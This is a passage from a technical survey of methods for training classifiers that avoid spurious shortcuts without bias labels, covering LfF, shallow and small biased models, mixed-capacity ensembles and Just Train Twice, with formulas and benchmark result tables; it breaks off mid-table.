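Colored MNIST can be used to classify digits, with colour as the bias, or colours, with the digit as the bias. The target and bias in Corrupted CIFAR-10 can be swapped in the same way. Nam and colleagues trained networks on both tasks for each dataset at 99% alignment, and compared them with networks trained on unbiased data.

| Dataset | Target | Bias | Unbiased accuracy after biased training (%) | After unbiased training (%) | Relative drop (%) |
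|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.3 | 96.4 | 47.8 |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97 | 100.0 | 0.03 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Corruption | 22.7 | 80.0 | 71.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corruption | Object | 98.3 | 99.6 | 1.3 |

The correlation is equally strong in both directions, so its strength cannot explain the difference. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if it lowers unbiased accuracy and benign otherwise. They conclude that a bias is malignant only when it is easier to learn than the target.

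A conference reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper doubted that "easier" was the right word. In these tests the harmful cue is always a colour or texture and the harmless one is a shape or object, so the results may only show that networks prefer texture. The reviewer added that the same bias might be harmful with one architecture or training length and harmless with another. Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias*, also note that the field has no theoretical definition of ease of learning. In practice, "easier" means "learned earlier", and checking this requires training a network and knowing which examples conflict with the bias.

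### Which examples a network fits first

Under a malignant bias, the training loss on bias-aligned examples quickly falls to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rises at first and starts to fall only once the loss on aligned examples is low. Nam and colleagues found that the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable under a benign bias.

The early rise happens because the network learns the colour rule. An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%, so its loss is about 2.3 on every image. When 99% of images are aligned, a network that has learned exactly how colour predicts the digit gives the digit indicated by the colour a probability of 99% and each of the others 0.11%. Its loss is 0.01 on an aligned image and 6.8 on a conflicting one.

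Nam and colleagues compare this with earlier work on mislabelled data, in which networks fitted common patterns first and random labels later. This suggests a weakness in the method, because late learning alone does not distinguish a rare but correctly labelled example from a mislabelled one.

### Two networks and two losses

LfF trains the biased model $f_B$ and the debiased model $f_D$ together. On each batch of images, it

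1. updates $f_B$ with a loss that favours examples it already classifies well,
2. gives each example a weight based on the two models' losses, and
3. updates $f_D$ with cross-entropy multiplied by those weights.

The loss in the first step is generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

$$\text{GCE}(p, y) = \frac{1 - p_y^q}{q}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \text{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p_y^q \, \frac{\partial\, \text{CE}}{\partial \theta}.$$

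Here $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives the correct class, CE is cross-entropy and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, GCE becomes cross-entropy. GCE's inventors designed it to limit the damage from wrong labels. LfF uses it because a bias-conflicting example acts like a mislabeled one for a network that is learning the bias. Nam and colleagues took $q = 0.7$ from the earlier work without tuning it.

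At this setting, the factor $p_y^q$ is 0.96 for an example with $p_y = 0.95$ and 0.12 for one with $p_y = 0.05$, but the second example still has the larger gradient. *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting* (2019) gives the total size of the gradient on the network's raw scores as $2p_y^q(1 - p_y)$, which is largest at $p_y = q/(q+1)$, or about 0.41 here. It is 0.10 for the first example and 0.23 for the second, compared with 0.10 and 1.90 under cross-entropy. If 99% of the images have $p_y = 0.95$ and 1% have $p_y = 0.05$, the second group's share of the total falls from 16% under cross-entropy to 2.4% under GCE. GCE therefore weakens the influence of conflicting examples but does not remove it. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the network as reinforcing its first predictions, so one that starts by using colour keeps using it.

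The weight in the second step is the relative difficulty score

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}.$$

Both models' predictions start near chance, so every weight begins near 0.5. Suppose that later in training, the biased model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct class of an aligned image, and the debiased model assigns 0.60. The losses are 0.051 and 0.511, so the image's weight is about 0.09. For a conflicting image with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.30, the losses are 3.00 and 1.20, and the weight is about 0.71.

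Weighting conflicting images eight times as heavily as aligned ones is not enough to balance a dataset with 99 aligned images for each conflicting one. With the probabilities above, the conflicting images' share of the debiased model's total gradient rises from 1.7% to only 12%. If the biased model gave aligned images a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.95, their weight would fall to 0.002 and the conflicting share would rise to 87%. LfF's performance therefore depends heavily on how confident the biased model is.

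The implementation also differs slightly from the formula. Nam and colleagues state in an appendix that they replace each loss with a moving average over training, with a decay of 0.7, to keep training stable. Vandenhirtz and colleagues report a further step that divides each loss by the largest loss in its class. If the largest losses were 6 for the biased model and 3 for the debiased one, this step would change the weights in the example from 0.09 and 0.71 to 0.05 and 0.55.

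Vandenhirtz and colleagues consider these adjustments distorting and use the weight $(1 - p_B)^q$ instead, where $p_B$ is the biased model's probability for the correct class. Debiased Focal Loss uses the same weight but requires someone to design the biased model. In their own architecture, which also reconstructs the images, the change raised accuracy on Colored MNIST at 99.5% alignment from 64.2% to 71.6%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 24.6% to 27.3%, still below LfF's 30.0%.

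### Results on digits and damaged photographs

The table gives unbiased accuracy as reported by Nam and colleagues. Its Corrupted CIFAR-10 results are for the first version of that dataset. Unlike LfF, Group DRO used the bias labels.

| Alignment (%) | Colored MNIST: ERM | LfF | Group DRO | Corrupted CIFAR-10: ERM | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.0 | 77.6 | 85.4 | 84.5 | 45.2 | 60.0 | 53.2 |
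| 98.0 | 62.3 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 30.2 | 49.4 | 40.2 |
| 99.0 | 50.3 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 22.7 | 41.4 | 32.1 |
| 99.5 | 35.3 | 63.4 | 59.7 | 17.9 | 31.7 | 29.3 |

LfF gained 8 to 28 points over ordinary training on the digits and 14 to 19 on the photographs. Its lead over Group DRO is less impressive than it looks, because Group DRO had very few conflicting images per group to learn from. At 99.5% alignment, Colored MNIST has 300 conflicting images spread over 90 combinations of digit and colour, or about three per group, which a network can easily memorise.

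LfF also improved accuracy when the bias was less obvious. Nam and colleagues made the image damage in Corrupted CIFAR-10 milder, and so harder to detect. At the mildest of four levels and 99% alignment, LfF raised accuracy from 35.4% to 52.1%, nearly as large a gain as at the harshest level.

On Colored MNIST, ordinary training classified all aligned images correctly but only about half of the conflicting ones. The debiased model scored about 80% on both. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, a reviewer pointed out that the debiased model scored only about 60% on aligned images, and asked whether it had to lose accuracy there to do better on the conflicting ones. Part of the loss is unavoidable. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, trained an ordinary network on an unbiased version of a similar dataset, and it scored 79.5% on aligned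 images, compared with 99.6% after biased training. The biased network gained the extra 20 points by recognising the corruption. But LfF's 60% is still well below 79.5%, so it also recognises objects less well than a network trained on unbiased data.

### CelebA and the BAR dataset

On CelebA, Nam and colleagues used gender as the bias attribute and hair colour and heavy make-up as targets. LfF raised unbiased accuracy from 70.3% to 84.2% for hair colour, close to Group DRO's 85.4%, and from 62.0% to 66.2% for make-up, where Group DRO reached 64.9%. On bias-conflicting images, Group DRO was more accurate than LfF for both targets, scoring 50.2% to LfF's 45.5% for make-up. The hair-colour gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since the ERM model of Liu and colleagues averaged 82.7% over the same four groups, although with a different network and test split.

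Nam and colleagues also built a dataset, Biased Action Recognition (BAR), because existing image sets tested only biases that researchers had already identified and labelled. BAR covers six actions, each with a typical place: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing on the surface of the water, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field and vaulting against the sky. They gathered photographs from two existing datasets and an image search, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether each showed the action and the typical place. The 1,941 photographs with the typical place form the training set, and 654 without it form the test set.

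Ordinary training scored 51.9% on BAR, ReBias 59.7% and LfF 63.0%. LfF beat ordinary training on all six actions, but there were only three runs, and the ordinary network's score had a standard deviation of 5.9 points. It is also unclear why LfF should help here, because a training set of typical scenes contains few conflicting examples to emphasise. Nam and colleagues suggest that LfF focuses on the harder training images. If so, the gain may come more from emphasising hard images in general than from emphasising conflicting ones, as the method was designed to do.

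### What the two parts contribute

Most of LfF's benefit comes from the loss used to train the biased model. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy at 99% alignment, the debiased model scored 49.9% on Colored MNIST, slightly below ordinary training, compared with 74.0% for full LfF. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it scored 25.2%, compared with 22.7% for ordinary training and 41.4% for full LfF.

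The formula for $W$ helps explain this. Two networks trained in similar ways have similar losses, so the weights stay near 0.5 for all examples and the debiased model in effect gets ordinary training. With GCE, the biased model's accuracy on conflicting images stayed close to random guessing, which kept the two networks' losses different.

The weighting rule also affects accuracy. When Nam and colleagues replaced it with RUBi's mask, accuracy on Colored MNIST at 99% alignment was 52.4%, only two points above ordinary training.

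### When the bias is not the easier cue

Another reviewer objected that LfF does use human knowledge, because someone training a system to recognise colours would want to keep the cue that the network learns first, and LfF would discourage it. Nam and colleagues accept in the published paper that a user must know whether the bias follows the assumed pattern, but describe this as a yes-or-no judgement that takes less effort than labelling examples. The judgement can be wrong, as in World B, where colour was the right cue and LfF did worse than ordinary training.

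A weaker correlation can cause trouble even if the bias is a simple colour. Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST with up to 20% conflicting images:

| Conflicting images in training (%) | ERM | LfF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 |
| 1 | 59.4 | 68.9 |
| 2 | 73.3 | 77.0 |
| 5 | 85.5 | 81.2 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| 20 | 94.9 | 70.2 |

They conclude that the bias is probably no longer the easier cue at 10% and 20%. The colours are no harder to see than before, so ease of learning must also depend on how often the cue is right. A user who does not know the strength of the bias cannot tell from the training data whether LfF will add 17 points or subtract 25.

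Published results disagree about the middle of this range. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, by Lee, Park and colleagues, reports the opposite ranking at 5% conflicting images, with 89.7% for LfF and 82.8% for ordinary training. The results may differ because the teams stopped training at different points. Lee and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached during a run. Zhao and colleagues compared both conventions at 5% and found that LfF scored 88.2% at its best epoch and 78.0% at its last, while ordinary training changed only from 85.7% to 85.3%. Picking the best epoch requires unbiased data, which a user of LfF is not supposed to need.

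LfF can fail in a different way when the training data has a second bias. Zhao and colleagues quote results on digits with two coloured backgrounds, where the left colour matches the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%. LfF scored 98.6% when only the left colour was misleading but 4.7% when only the right one was. The biased model had probably learned the left colour, the stronger cue, and the debiased model then relied on the right colour instead of the digit.

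### Too few conflicting examples

Reweighting can only emphasise examples that are in the training set. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues tested this limitation in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023), using photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects. Their training set included every shape and every colour but left out some combinations, such as blue cubes, which appeared in the test set. Most existing debiasing methods did no better than ordinary training.

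Their own method, uLA, changes both parts of LfF. For the biased model, they first train a network without class labels, by having it recognise altered copies of the same image, and then fit a simple linear classifier to its features. They count how often each true class $y$ occurs with each prediction $\hat{y}_B$ of this classifier, and train the debiased model's scores $h_y(x)$ through

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(h_y(x) + \log \hat{p}(y \mid \hat{y}_B)\right).$$

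This works like the product of experts, but uses a table of frequencies instead of the biased model's probabilities. It gave consistent gains on the missing combinations. Some of the gains may come from the pretrained features, since the debiased model also starts from them.

When conflicting examples are very rare, knowing exactly which ones they are is not enough. Zhao and colleagues gave two methods this information on Colored MNIST. The first was plain reweighting, which gives the small conflicting group and the large aligned group fixed total weights. It scored 56.0% with 180 conflicting images, but only 27.3% with 60 and 22.9% with 30. This happens because the network soon memorises the few conflicting images, after which their gradients shrink and the aligned images dominate training again.

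Their alternative, gradient alignment, adjusts the balance at every step. It multiplies the loss on aligned examples by

$$r = \frac{\sum_{\text{conflicting}} (1 - p_y)}{\gamma \sum_{\text{aligned}} (1 - p_y)},$$

where $p_y$ is the model's current probability for the correct class and $\gamma$ is a constant between 1 and 2 in their experiments. As the model masters the conflicting examples, the aligned ones lose influence too. With the same information, this scored 68.0%, 60.0% and 53.9%. LfF's weights have no such control, because each depends only on the losses for a single example.

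### Wrong labels that look like conflicting examples

If most 3s are green and someone labels a green 3 as a 7, the biased model gives the label 7 a low probability. LfF therefore assigns the image a large weight, just as it would for a correctly labelled green 7. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) found that LfF's weights for mislabelled aligned images overlapped heavily with its weights for correctly labelled conflicting ones. As more wrong labels were added to Colored MNIST, LfF's performance fell below that of ordinary training.

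Even a small label error rate can make mislabeled images outnumber the useful ones. Ahn and Yun add noise by redrawing some labels at random from the ten classes. If they redraw 10% of the labels in a set of 60,000 images, about 5,400 labels will be wrong. If 1% of the images conflict with the bias, the set contains only 600 of the examples that LfF is meant to find.

Removing the wrong labels first does not solve the problem. The existing methods that Ahn and Yun tried also discarded many of the conflicting images, because those are hard to learn too. Their method, DENEB, first trains a biased model on examples with low loss. It then measures, without using the labels, the entropy of that model's predictions, meaning how evenly they are spread over the classes. To train the final model, DENEB samples high-entropy images more often and uses a loss that tolerates wrong labels. On Colored MNIST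 with 1% conflicting images and 10% noise, DENEB reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training.

Unlike LfF, DENEB needs a biased model that uses shape as well as colour. Such a model has low entropy on a green 3 mislabelled as a 7, because colour and shape both indicate a 3, and high entropy on a real green 7, because colour and shape conflict. A model that used colour alone would be equally confident about both images, so its entropy could not distinguish them.

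Some debiasing methods are less sensitive to label noise. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) describes a test on coloured digits with 1% random labels. One method that gives extra weight to minority examples scored far below the others, which all had perfect scores.

### Biased models that learn the target

LfF also fails if the biased model learns to classify the conflicting examples, because their weights then fall. GCE only partly prevents this. Lee and colleagues compared LfF's biased model with one trained using actual bias labels. LfF's model did better on unbiased test data, so it had learned some of the target attribute. It also separated the weights of aligned and conflicting examples less clearly, and the resulting debiased model was less accurate.

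They then tested the cause directly by removing examples from the biased model's training set but not the debiased model's. When the biased model was trained with ordinary cross-entropy and 1% of the images conflicted with the bias, the debiased model scored 58.5% on Colored MNIST. Removing 80% of the conflicting images raised this to 81.6%. When they also removed 80% of the aligned images, the score fell to 63.2%, so the biased model needs many examples that show the bias and few that contradict it.

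Zhao and colleagues used average precision, which is 100% for a perfect ranking, to measure how well different biased models rank conflicting examples above aligned ones. On Colored MNIST at 98% alignment, average precision was 27.0% for an ordinary network and 37.0% for LfF's GCE model. Averaging the GCE model's scores over all epochs, instead of using only the last epoch's, raised its average precision to 89.3%. The GCE model had therefore distinguished most of the conflicting examples early in training, but later memorised them. Test accuracy might not reveal this, because a network can memorise particular conflicting images and still classify new ones poorly.

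On a version of CelebA with 99% alignment, Zhao and colleagues found that LfF's unbiased accuracy fell from 84.4% at the best epoch to 61.0% at the last, ten points below that of ordinary training at the same stage.

### Later repairs of the biased model

Lee and colleagues' fix, BiasEnsemble, removes conflicting examples automatically. It trains five networks with GCE for only 500 steps each, then drops an example from the biased model's training set if at least three of the networks give its correct class a probability below 99%. On Colored MNIST at 99% alignment, this kept almost all aligned images and only 1.4% of the conflicting ones. The filter was much less reliable on the real photographs in BAR, where it kept 51% of the conflicting images.

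The table shows unbiased accuracy with 1% conflicting images. BFFHQ is a set of face photographs with age as the target and gender as the bias, and Dogs & Cats uses fur colour as the bias.

| Unbiased accuracy (%) | ERM | LfF | LfF with BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.1 | 76.8 | 81.2 |
| BFFHQ | 61.0 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| Dogs & Cats | 48.1 | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| BAR | 70.6 | 70.2 | 73.4 |

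These are best-epoch scores, which flatter all the methods. LfF showed no gain on this version of BAR, unlike in the original experiment.

Zhao and colleagues train two biased models side by side, using only examples that both classify with confidence. If just one model is confident about an example, they assume that model has memorised it and adjust the model to undo the memorisation. Together with averaging over epochs, this raised average precision on Colored MNIST to 98.8%. With gradient alignment as the second stage, the debiased model's accuracy was 89.5% using their biased models and 76.6% using LfF's. The gain on CelebA was smaller, from 84.2% to 89.1%. *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, by Kim, Hwang and colleagues, also uses several biased models, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and gives more weight to examples that more of them misclassify.

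Another way to prevent memorisation is to train the biased model only on generated images. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) trains an image generator on the biased dataset and uses it to produce new images for each class. Generators tend to reproduce the typical look of a class, so most of these images should show the bias. After training on them, the biased model classifies the real training images. Real images that it misclassifies with an unusually high loss count as conflicting, and Group DRO uses this split in place of group labels. Ciranni and colleagues expect the approach to work when at least about 95% of the data are aligned. With a weaker bias, the generator would also produce many conflicting images.

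Stopping the biased model's training early takes much less computation. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest one or two epochs of ordinary cross-entropy as a simpler baseline than GCE. In 2026, De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a biased model on Biased MNIST for a single epoch, and its predictions closely matched the actual colours. With those predictions in place of bias labels, their method scored 90.4% at $\rho = 0.997$, about 24 points above ordinary training. However, colour is about the easiest bias to learn in one epoch, and Ciranni and colleagues regard such a short limit as tailored to a particular dataset.

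## Finding hard examples with small or briefly trained models

LfF uses a special loss to keep its biased model from learning the target attribute. Four papers from 2020 and 2021 instead limit the biased model's training examples, parameters or training time. A model limited in this way should learn the shortcut and not much else. Its errors then indicate which examples the debiased model should concentrate on.

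### Few training examples

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych first measured how quickly BERT learns a planted shortcut. They added a number to the hypothesis in 30% of MultiNLI's training pairs. In 60% to 90% of those pairs, depending on the run, the number encoded the correct label. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs whose number matched the correct label and close to 0% on pairs whose number didn't.

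A model stopped that early still makes a poor biased model, because nearly all its predictions have low confidence. Most had a probability of about 0.4, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing among three classes. Suppose the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.4 on a bias-aligned pair and 0.3 on a conflicting one. Reweighting by one minus that probability gives weights of 0.6 and 0.7, which are almost the same. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, the weights would be 0.05 and 0.97.

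Training for several epochs on a small sample makes the biased model confident enough. For MultiNLI, this model is a copy of BERT trained for three epochs on 2,000 of the 392,000 pairs. It then scores the remaining pairs, which it cannot have memorised because it has not seen them. Utama and colleagues choose the sample size and number of epochs so that accuracy on the unseen pairs is 60% to 70% and more than 90% of predictions have a probability above 0.9. They can check both conditions without knowing what the bias is.

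This "shallow model" replaces the hand-built biased model in three existing losses: reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation. Confidence regularisation trains a teacher network in the ordinary way, then trains the debiased model to match the teacher's probabilities. Where the shallow model gives the correct label a high probability, the method first makes the teacher's probabilities less certain. The debiased model can still learn from these bias-aligned examples, but it is trained to be less confident about them.

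Because a shallow model may pick up several biases at once, these losses can discount a large part of the data. An optional step called annealing gradually restores some of it. At step $t$ of $T$, it replaces the shallow model's probability for class $j$ with

$$\frac{p_{b,j}^{\alpha_t}}{\sum_k p_{b,k}^{\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \frac{t(1-a)}{T}.$$

The exponent falls from 1 to $a$, which the paper sets to 0.8. By the end of training, an output of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) becomes (0.83, 0.08, 0.08), and if the first class is correct, the example's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.17. With $a = 0$, the process would become ordinary training by the end, and this setting eliminated the gains in a test on duplicate questions.

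The table shows accuracy on MultiNLI and FEVER, and F1 for duplicate pairs on Quora, a set of question pairs. Shortcuts fail on the matching tests, which are HANS for MultiNLI, the symmetric version of FEVER for FEVER, and PAWS for Quora. PAWS contains question pairs that share most of their words, and the table shows F1 for its non-duplicate pairs.

| Training method | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER symmetric | Quora duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
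|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 87.9 | 17.6 |
| Reweighting | 81.4 | 68.6 | 87.2 | 65.6 | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| Reweighting, annealed | 82.3 | 69.7 | 87.1 | 65.5 | 79.4 | 61.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 65.3 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Product of experts, annealed | 81.9 | 66.8 | 85.9 | 65.8 | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 | 83.9 | 33.1 |

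On HANS, the gains of 5 to 8 points are close to those from using biased models built to detect word overlap, which gave 67.9% to 69.2% with the same loss functions. The PAWS gains are much larger but come with larger drops on other examples. Reweighting lost 12 points on Quora duplicates and 5 on PAWS duplicates, so part of its gain probably comes from answering "not a duplicate" more often.

The FEVER gains of 2 to 3 points are hard to compare with gains from methods that target known biases, because the paper took those methods' results from earlier publications. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts scored about 66%, but their baseline was 56.5% instead of 63.1%. The comparison may mix two versions of the symmetric test, since *IBADR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists ordinary BERT at 56.5% on one and 63.8% on the other.

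Not targeting a specific bias may improve accuracy on other datasets. Utama and colleagues tested MultiNLI models on four other inference datasets. With confidence regularisation, using the shallow model as the biased model raised accuracy over ordinary training by 1.1 points on average and didn't lower it on any dataset. Using a biased model built for word overlap raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on average and lowered it on two datasets.

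Wang and colleagues later used the same kind of shallow model to guide a text generator. They grouped training pairs into levels by the shallow model's confidence in the correct label, trained the generator to produce pairs at a given level, and then generated new pairs at the less biased levels. Adding these to the training data raised HANS accuracy from 61.2% to 71.7% and MultiNLI accuracy slightly.

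### Few parameters

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) limit the biased model's size by using TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million. They train TinyBERT on all the data, and it reaches 67% accuracy on MultiNLI. They then freeze it and train BERT in a product of experts with it.

To see what TinyBERT had learned, they sorted 1,000 of its most confident errors on the training set by hand. In 46% of them it had wrongly predicted contradiction, and nearly all of these (43% of the total) had a negation word in the hypothesis. In 51% it had wrongly predicted entailment, and in most of these (also 43% of the total) the two sentences shared at least five words. So the small model had learned both of the best-known biases in MultiNLI without any guidance. The evidence is stronger for the negation bias, since long sentences on the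 same subject often share five words anyway.

The next table splits HANS into pairs where word overlap gives the right answer ("entailed") and pairs where it gives the wrong one.

| Accuracy (%) | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT alone | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 50.1 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
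| BERT, product plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 |

On HANS, the product of experts gains 30 points on non-entailed pairs but loses 17 on entailed ones, so its average gain is about 6 points. It also loses 3 points on MultiNLI. Adding ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 0.3 recovers most of the drop on MultiNLI and keeps almost all of the average gain on HANS. On question answering, the plain product raises F1 from 54.0 to 54.9 on Adversarial SQuAD but lowers it from 88.7 to 83.1 on ordinary SQuAD. The combined loss does better than the plain product on both, with scores of 56.8 and 86.5.

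The small model has to stay weak. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a model of 41 million parameters, the debiased BERT model scored 97% on the non-entailed HANS pairs, but 3% on the entailed ones and 28% on MultiNLI. A model that never predicted "entailed" would do about as well on HANS overall. The larger biased model classified most examples correctly, so the debiased model had little left to learn except to predict different labels on the examples the larger one got wrong.

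### Training the small and large networks together

In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) ran into the same problem when they froze a small trained network and used it in their 2019 ensemble method. The results were always poor, sometimes close to chance. They had picked small networks that did well on their own, which may explain why freezing failed for them and worked with TinyBERT.

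Their solution is to train both networks at once and let them divide the work. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(\text{ensemble}) + w\,\text{CE}(\text{small network}),$$

with $w = 0.2$. Either network could learn a simple pattern, but learning it in the small one also lowers the second term. Only the large network can learn complex patterns well. At test time, it normally makes the predictions alone.

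This incentive is weak, so the method also pushes the two networks to be independent given the label. On each batch, it fits a simple classifier to each network's outputs separately to predict the label. It then multiplies the two predictions, adjusting for how common each class is. If both networks contain the same information, the product counts it twice. For example, suppose there are two equally common labels, and both networks detect a colour that indicates the right one 85% of the time. Each classifier gives the label indicated by the colour a probability of 85%, but their product gives it 97%, which is overconfident and raises the average loss from 0.42 to 0.55. Training can remove this extra loss by making one of the networks stop encoding colour.

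Each cell in the table gives accuracy on a test where the bias misleads, then in-distribution accuracy. The last column shows results with a biased model built for a known bias. The digits have coloured backgrounds that match the class in 90% of training images, and "MultiNLI hard" contains pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. The animal test uses photographs that a classifier limited to small patches mostly misclassifies.

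| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixed capacity | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 67.8 / 95.5 | 81.2 / 93.9 | 84.6 / 91.2 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 57.7 / 77.0 | 68.4 / 74.0 | 70.3 / 70.8 |
| MultiNLI hard | 75.6 / 84.3 | 77.6 / 83.3 | 79.8 / 76.9 |
| ImageNet animals | 78.4 / 90.7 | 80.0 / 90.1 | 87.7 / 78.4 |

The mixed-capacity ensemble improved less than the known-bias model on each of these tests, but its performance on ordinary data also dropped less. On HANS, it scored 64.4%, compared with 61.0% for ordinary training.

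The independence step mattered most on VQA-CP, where removing it cut the large network's accuracy to 37.3%. The 68.4% in the table was obtained by also using the small network to rule out answers to which it gives almost zero probability, such as "yes" to a question starting "How many". Without this filtering, the score was 66.1%. On the animals, the independence step slightly lowered accuracy.

The two networks need to differ in size. When Clark and colleagues gave both the same architecture, the method often did worse than ordinary training. The network meant to capture the bias often did as well as the other on ordinary data, which suggests that it had learned the complex patterns too.

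### Few epochs: Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues, is simpler than any of these. It has two stages:

1. Train a network with ERM for $T$ epochs and collect the training examples it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
2. Train a new network from the start with extra weight on the error set, by minimising

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; (x,y)) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x,y)).$$

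Each epoch of the second stage includes $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ copies of every example in the error set. The first stage has to stop early because a large network would eventually classify every training example correctly, leaving the error set empty.

The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy. Only Group DRO had group labels for the training set, but all the methods used group labels on a validation set for tuning. A later section examines this use of labels.

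| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 96.0 / 75.9 | 91.2 / 78.0 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 85.1 / 77.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 82.0 / 68.0 | 80.8 / 70.2 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 | 92.5 / 58.8 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

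On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO, with a range from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments result is less impressive because simply balancing the two labels also matches Group DRO there, as Liu and colleagues note. On CelebA, JTT's average accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

### What the error set contains

On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the worst group, waterbirds on land, but this group made up only 19.1% of the set. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group was, which is enough to work out approximate counts. For illustration, the last column is calculated with the error set repeated 50 times in the second stage.

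| Group | Training images | In the error set | Original share (%) | Share after repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73 | 21 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 4 | 20 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1 | 14 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22 | 44 |

More than half of the error set is bias-aligned. It includes waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class and a briefly trained network therefore tends to predict "landbird". When Liu and colleagues removed these images, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. JTT on Waterbirds therefore corrects for class imbalance as well as for the correlation between bird and background.

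Replacing each image in JTT's error set with a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. So JTT seems to work by roughly rebalancing the groups, and the difficulty of individual images makes little difference.

The error set was much less informative on MultiNLI, where the worst group made up 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data. That fits the smaller gain on MultiNLI.

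### Why a fixed set beats the highest losses

An older approach also puts extra weight on examples with high loss but chooses them afresh throughout training. Distributionally robust optimisation of the conditional value at risk (CVaR DRO) minimises the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ training examples:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta) = \max_{S:\, |S| = \alpha n} \; \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i \in S} \ell_i(\theta).$$

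If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, no group's average training loss can exceed $J_{\text{CVaR}}$, whatever the groups are. But the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss may come mostly from other groups, and then the bound gives little information about the group that needs help.

This happened on CelebA, where the best setting, $\alpha = 0.00852$, selected about 1,387 images, the same as the number of blond men in the training set. The selection included only 13% of the blond men, while JTT's larger error set included 94.7%. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the highest-loss images during training, and at times as few as 20% of that group received extra weight.

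Liu and colleagues tested whether the changing selection was the cause by recomputing JTT's error set during the second stage. With a new set every 10 or 20 epochs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from the standard 86.7% to 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively. With a new set every 30 or 50 epochs, it was 86.8% and 88.6%. A likely reason frequent updates hurt is that the debiased model soon fits the examples with extra weight, which then drop out of the set before the model has learned a rule that covers new ones.

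### What each restriction assumes

All four methods assume that the bias is easier to learn than the target attribute, but each relies on a different meaning of "easier".

| Restriction | What has to be true | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | A small sample is enough to learn the bias but not the task | One shallow model never got beyond random guessing |
| Few parameters | The bias needs a smaller network than the task does | With a biased model of 41 million parameters, accuracy on MultiNLI fell to 28% |
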